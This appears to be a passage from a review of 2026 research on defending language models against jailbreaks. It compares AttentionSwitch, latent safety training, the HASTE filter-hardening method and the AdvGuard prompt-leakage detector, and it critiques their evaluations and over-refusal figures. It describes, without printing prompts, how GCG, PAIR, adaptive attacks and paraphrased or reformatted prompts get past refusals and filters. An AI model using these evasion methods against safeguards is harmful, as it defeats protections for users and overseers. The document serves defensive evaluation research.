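The strongest attack more than doubles the harm score, to about a quarter of the undefended model's score. Even this may understate the danger, because a longer search might find better suffixes. A lower loss means a better attack, and the attack reached a lower loss with the extra term than without it. Since the extra term can only add to the loss, the search without it must have missed suffixes that were better by its own measure.

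*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* reports no attack designed against its finished defence. Its GCG scores without the defence match those in the earlier paper to two decimals, which suggests it reused the same ready-made prompts.

### Training on plain requests alone

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a result in *AttentionSwitch* that complicates the case for using adversarial examples of any kind. Their defence does not change the model's weights. It multiplies the outputs of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens. A learned rule sets each multiplier according to the text. Training uses only 15 harmful prompts, paired with the model's own refusals, and 15 harmless ones.

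They tested five models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters on nine kinds of harmful prompt, with 235 prompts of each kind. These were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, PAIR, GCG and five other attacks that, like GCG, add optimised tokens. The table shows rejection rates averaged over the five models. Its "six others" column covers PAIR and the five attacks similar to GCG, none of which are in any of the training sets. Over-refusal was measured on a set of harmless questions other than OR-Bench.

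| Harmful training prompts | Written by people | GCG | Six others | All nine | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.2% | 69.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 8.64% |
| 15 plain requests | 94.4% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| 15 written by people | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| 15 from GCG | 93.7% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| 5 of each kind | 88.7% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 96.58% | 10.08% |

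A model trained only on plain requests rejects 96.44% of the test prompts, almost the same as the 96.58% for the model trained on three kinds of prompts. Leaving plain requests out of the average lowers the first model's rate only to 96.1%.

The near tie results from two differences that offset each other. Training on the mixture gives better protection against GCG and the six other families, but worse protection against jailbreaks written by people, even though the mixture contains five of them. Most of that gap comes from two of the five models. With five examples of a kind, the results may depend heavily on which five the researchers draw.

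Compared with training on plain requests, training on jailbreaks written by people reduces the number of harmful prompts that get through from about 36 to about 17 per 1,000. On the six attack families that neither training set includes, the number that get through also falls by almost half. However, the share of ordinary prompts that receive a helpful answer falls from 98.52% to 97.00%.

If this result holds for other defences, adversarial examples would add only the last few points of protection on tests like these. The result would also weaken Simko and colleagues' argument that plain harmful requests reveal too little about a model's state when it complies. A mining step that takes hours of computation would then need to provide a clear gain over plain requests, and the triplet defence's own comparison was too small to show one.

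This may not hold everywhere. In the Qwen experiment in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, fine-tuning the model to refuse plain harmful requests, without attacking its hidden states, left it much more vulnerable than training with attacks did. Perhaps the outcome depends on what a defence can change. AttentionSwitch learns only around ten thousand numbers, all of which scale what the model already computes, so it may be able to do little more than strengthen the model's existing refusals. Fine-tuning can instead learn something narrower that fits the training prompts.

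Adaptive attacks also succeed much more often. When Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the version trained on plain requests, it rejected 85.23% of the prompts on average. It rejects about 94.7% of prompts from the ordinary versions of these attacks, so nearly three times as many get through when the attacks are adaptive. They did not repeat this test for the versions trained on jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether jailbreak examples help more against adaptive attacks.

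### Filters retrained on prompts they missed

Some developers leave the language model unchanged and put a filter in front of it, usually a much smaller model that labels each prompt as harmless or malicious. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the security conference NDSS, applies hard-negative mining to such a filter. All five authors work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company with a commercial interest in such defences.

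In each round of HASTE, GPT-4o writes new malicious prompts based on five existing ones, and a judge model checks whether they draw harmful answers from a target model. The filter then classifies the prompts, and the malicious ones it labels harmless become starting points for the next round. Optional steps paraphrase the prompts, change their punctuation and capitals, or put them in another format. The search uses the filter's mistakes but not its gradients.

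In the most aggressive version, which also paraphrases, the original filter's accuracy fell from 95.91% to 37.00% after one round and to 31.76% after ten. The total drop is 64 percentage points, or two thirds of the original accuracy, though the paper's abstract calls it a reduction in detection of about 64%.

Part of the drop may come from harmless prompts that the filter flagged as attacks. Chen and colleagues report that half of the prompts in each round's data are harmless. If that includes the test data, a filter that missed every attack but passed every harmless prompt would be 50% accurate, so a filter with 31.76% accuracy must have flagged at least 36% of the harmless prompts. Similarly, when all the optional changes were applied to the prompts in their separate evaluation set, the original filter still caught between 92% and 98% of each type of attack, but its accuracy on harmless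 prompts fell from 70.4% to 27.6%.

They then retrained the filter on the generated prompts and tested it on the evaluation set, which they had kept out of the rounds:

| Prompts used for retraining | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 82.12% | 82.12% |
| New prompts, no mining | 81.06% | 92.80% |
| New prompts, paraphrased, no mining | 93.94% | 94.14% |
| Mined prompts, six versions | 92.82–93.94% | 93.03–94.44% |

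Mining reaches high accuracy in half as many rounds as plain generation, which Chen and colleagues present as its main benefit. But paraphrasing alone is just as quick and ends up within 0.3 points of the best mined version. They suggest that filters trained on mined prompts may be more robust in ways that their evaluation set is too easy to show. That is possible, and they could have checked it by testing the paraphrase-trained filter on the mined prompts.

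Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. After five rounds, one version with mining gains 19.9 points on harmless prompts, 6.2 on disguised text such as misspellings and encodings, and at most 1.3 on the other types of attack. On test prompts with altered wording, punctuation and format, the same filter gains 62.7 points on harmless prompts but catches fewer attacks. Its detection of role-play prompts, for example, falls from 98.4% to 88.2%. The results by type may be unreliable, because two versions with different overall accuracies have identical entries for every type.

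These results do not show whether retraining helped against attack families that HASTE had not generated. The evaluation prompts are new, but they come from the same collection as the starting prompts and fall into the same categories.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A researcher with several attack families can test for this directly. With four families, the researcher trains the filter on three and tests it on the fourth, repeats this until each family has been left out once, and averages the four results.

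*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested AdvGuard, a filter for attacks that try to extract an application's hidden instructions, on families of attacks left out of its training. Its mean recall (the share of attacks it caught) on those families was 99.98%, with no false alarms.

The filter's design may explain much of this score. AdvGuard first checks each query by itself, then links queries with similar meanings from the same session. A neural network checks these links for suspicious patterns. Attacks that refine a query step by step tend to leave a chain of similar queries, whatever method they use. A left-out family of this type may therefore produce patterns much like those of the other three families.

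Looking for a feature that many attacks share is a sensible way to build a filter, so the score isn't necessarily misleading, but it applies only to new attacks with that feature. Nayan and colleagues note that some attacks need only one query and that the queries in a repeated attack can differ from each other. Their threat model also excludes attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

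Another result suggests that the test on left-out attack families was fairly easy. When attacks were mixed with various kinds of harmless traffic, AdvGuard's recall ranged from 91.14% to 100%, with false alarms on up to 3.4% of harmless queries. Left-out families are supposed to be a harder test than this, but AdvGuard scored higher on them. The surrounding traffic may affect this filter more than whether an attack family is new.

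They also ran AdvGuard during two attacks that adjust their queries to the responses they get. At most 1% of hidden instructions leaked word for word, and at most 9% leaked in part. These attacks react to being blocked, but they were not redesigned to avoid sending a series of similar queries.

The AttentionSwitch results show how much the grouping of attacks can matter when testing on unseen ones. Models trained on GCG prompts alone reject 98.3% of the five other attacks that add optimised tokens, 93.7% of jailbreaks written by people and 92.3% of PAIR prompts. Models trained on plain requests reject 97.0%, 94.4% and 93.8%, respectively. Training on GCG prompts therefore helps against similar attacks but brings no measurable gain against the rest. If a model were trained on one optimised-token attack and tested on another, the result would suggest good protection against an unseen family.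 Leaving the whole group out of training would make the test harder and more informative.
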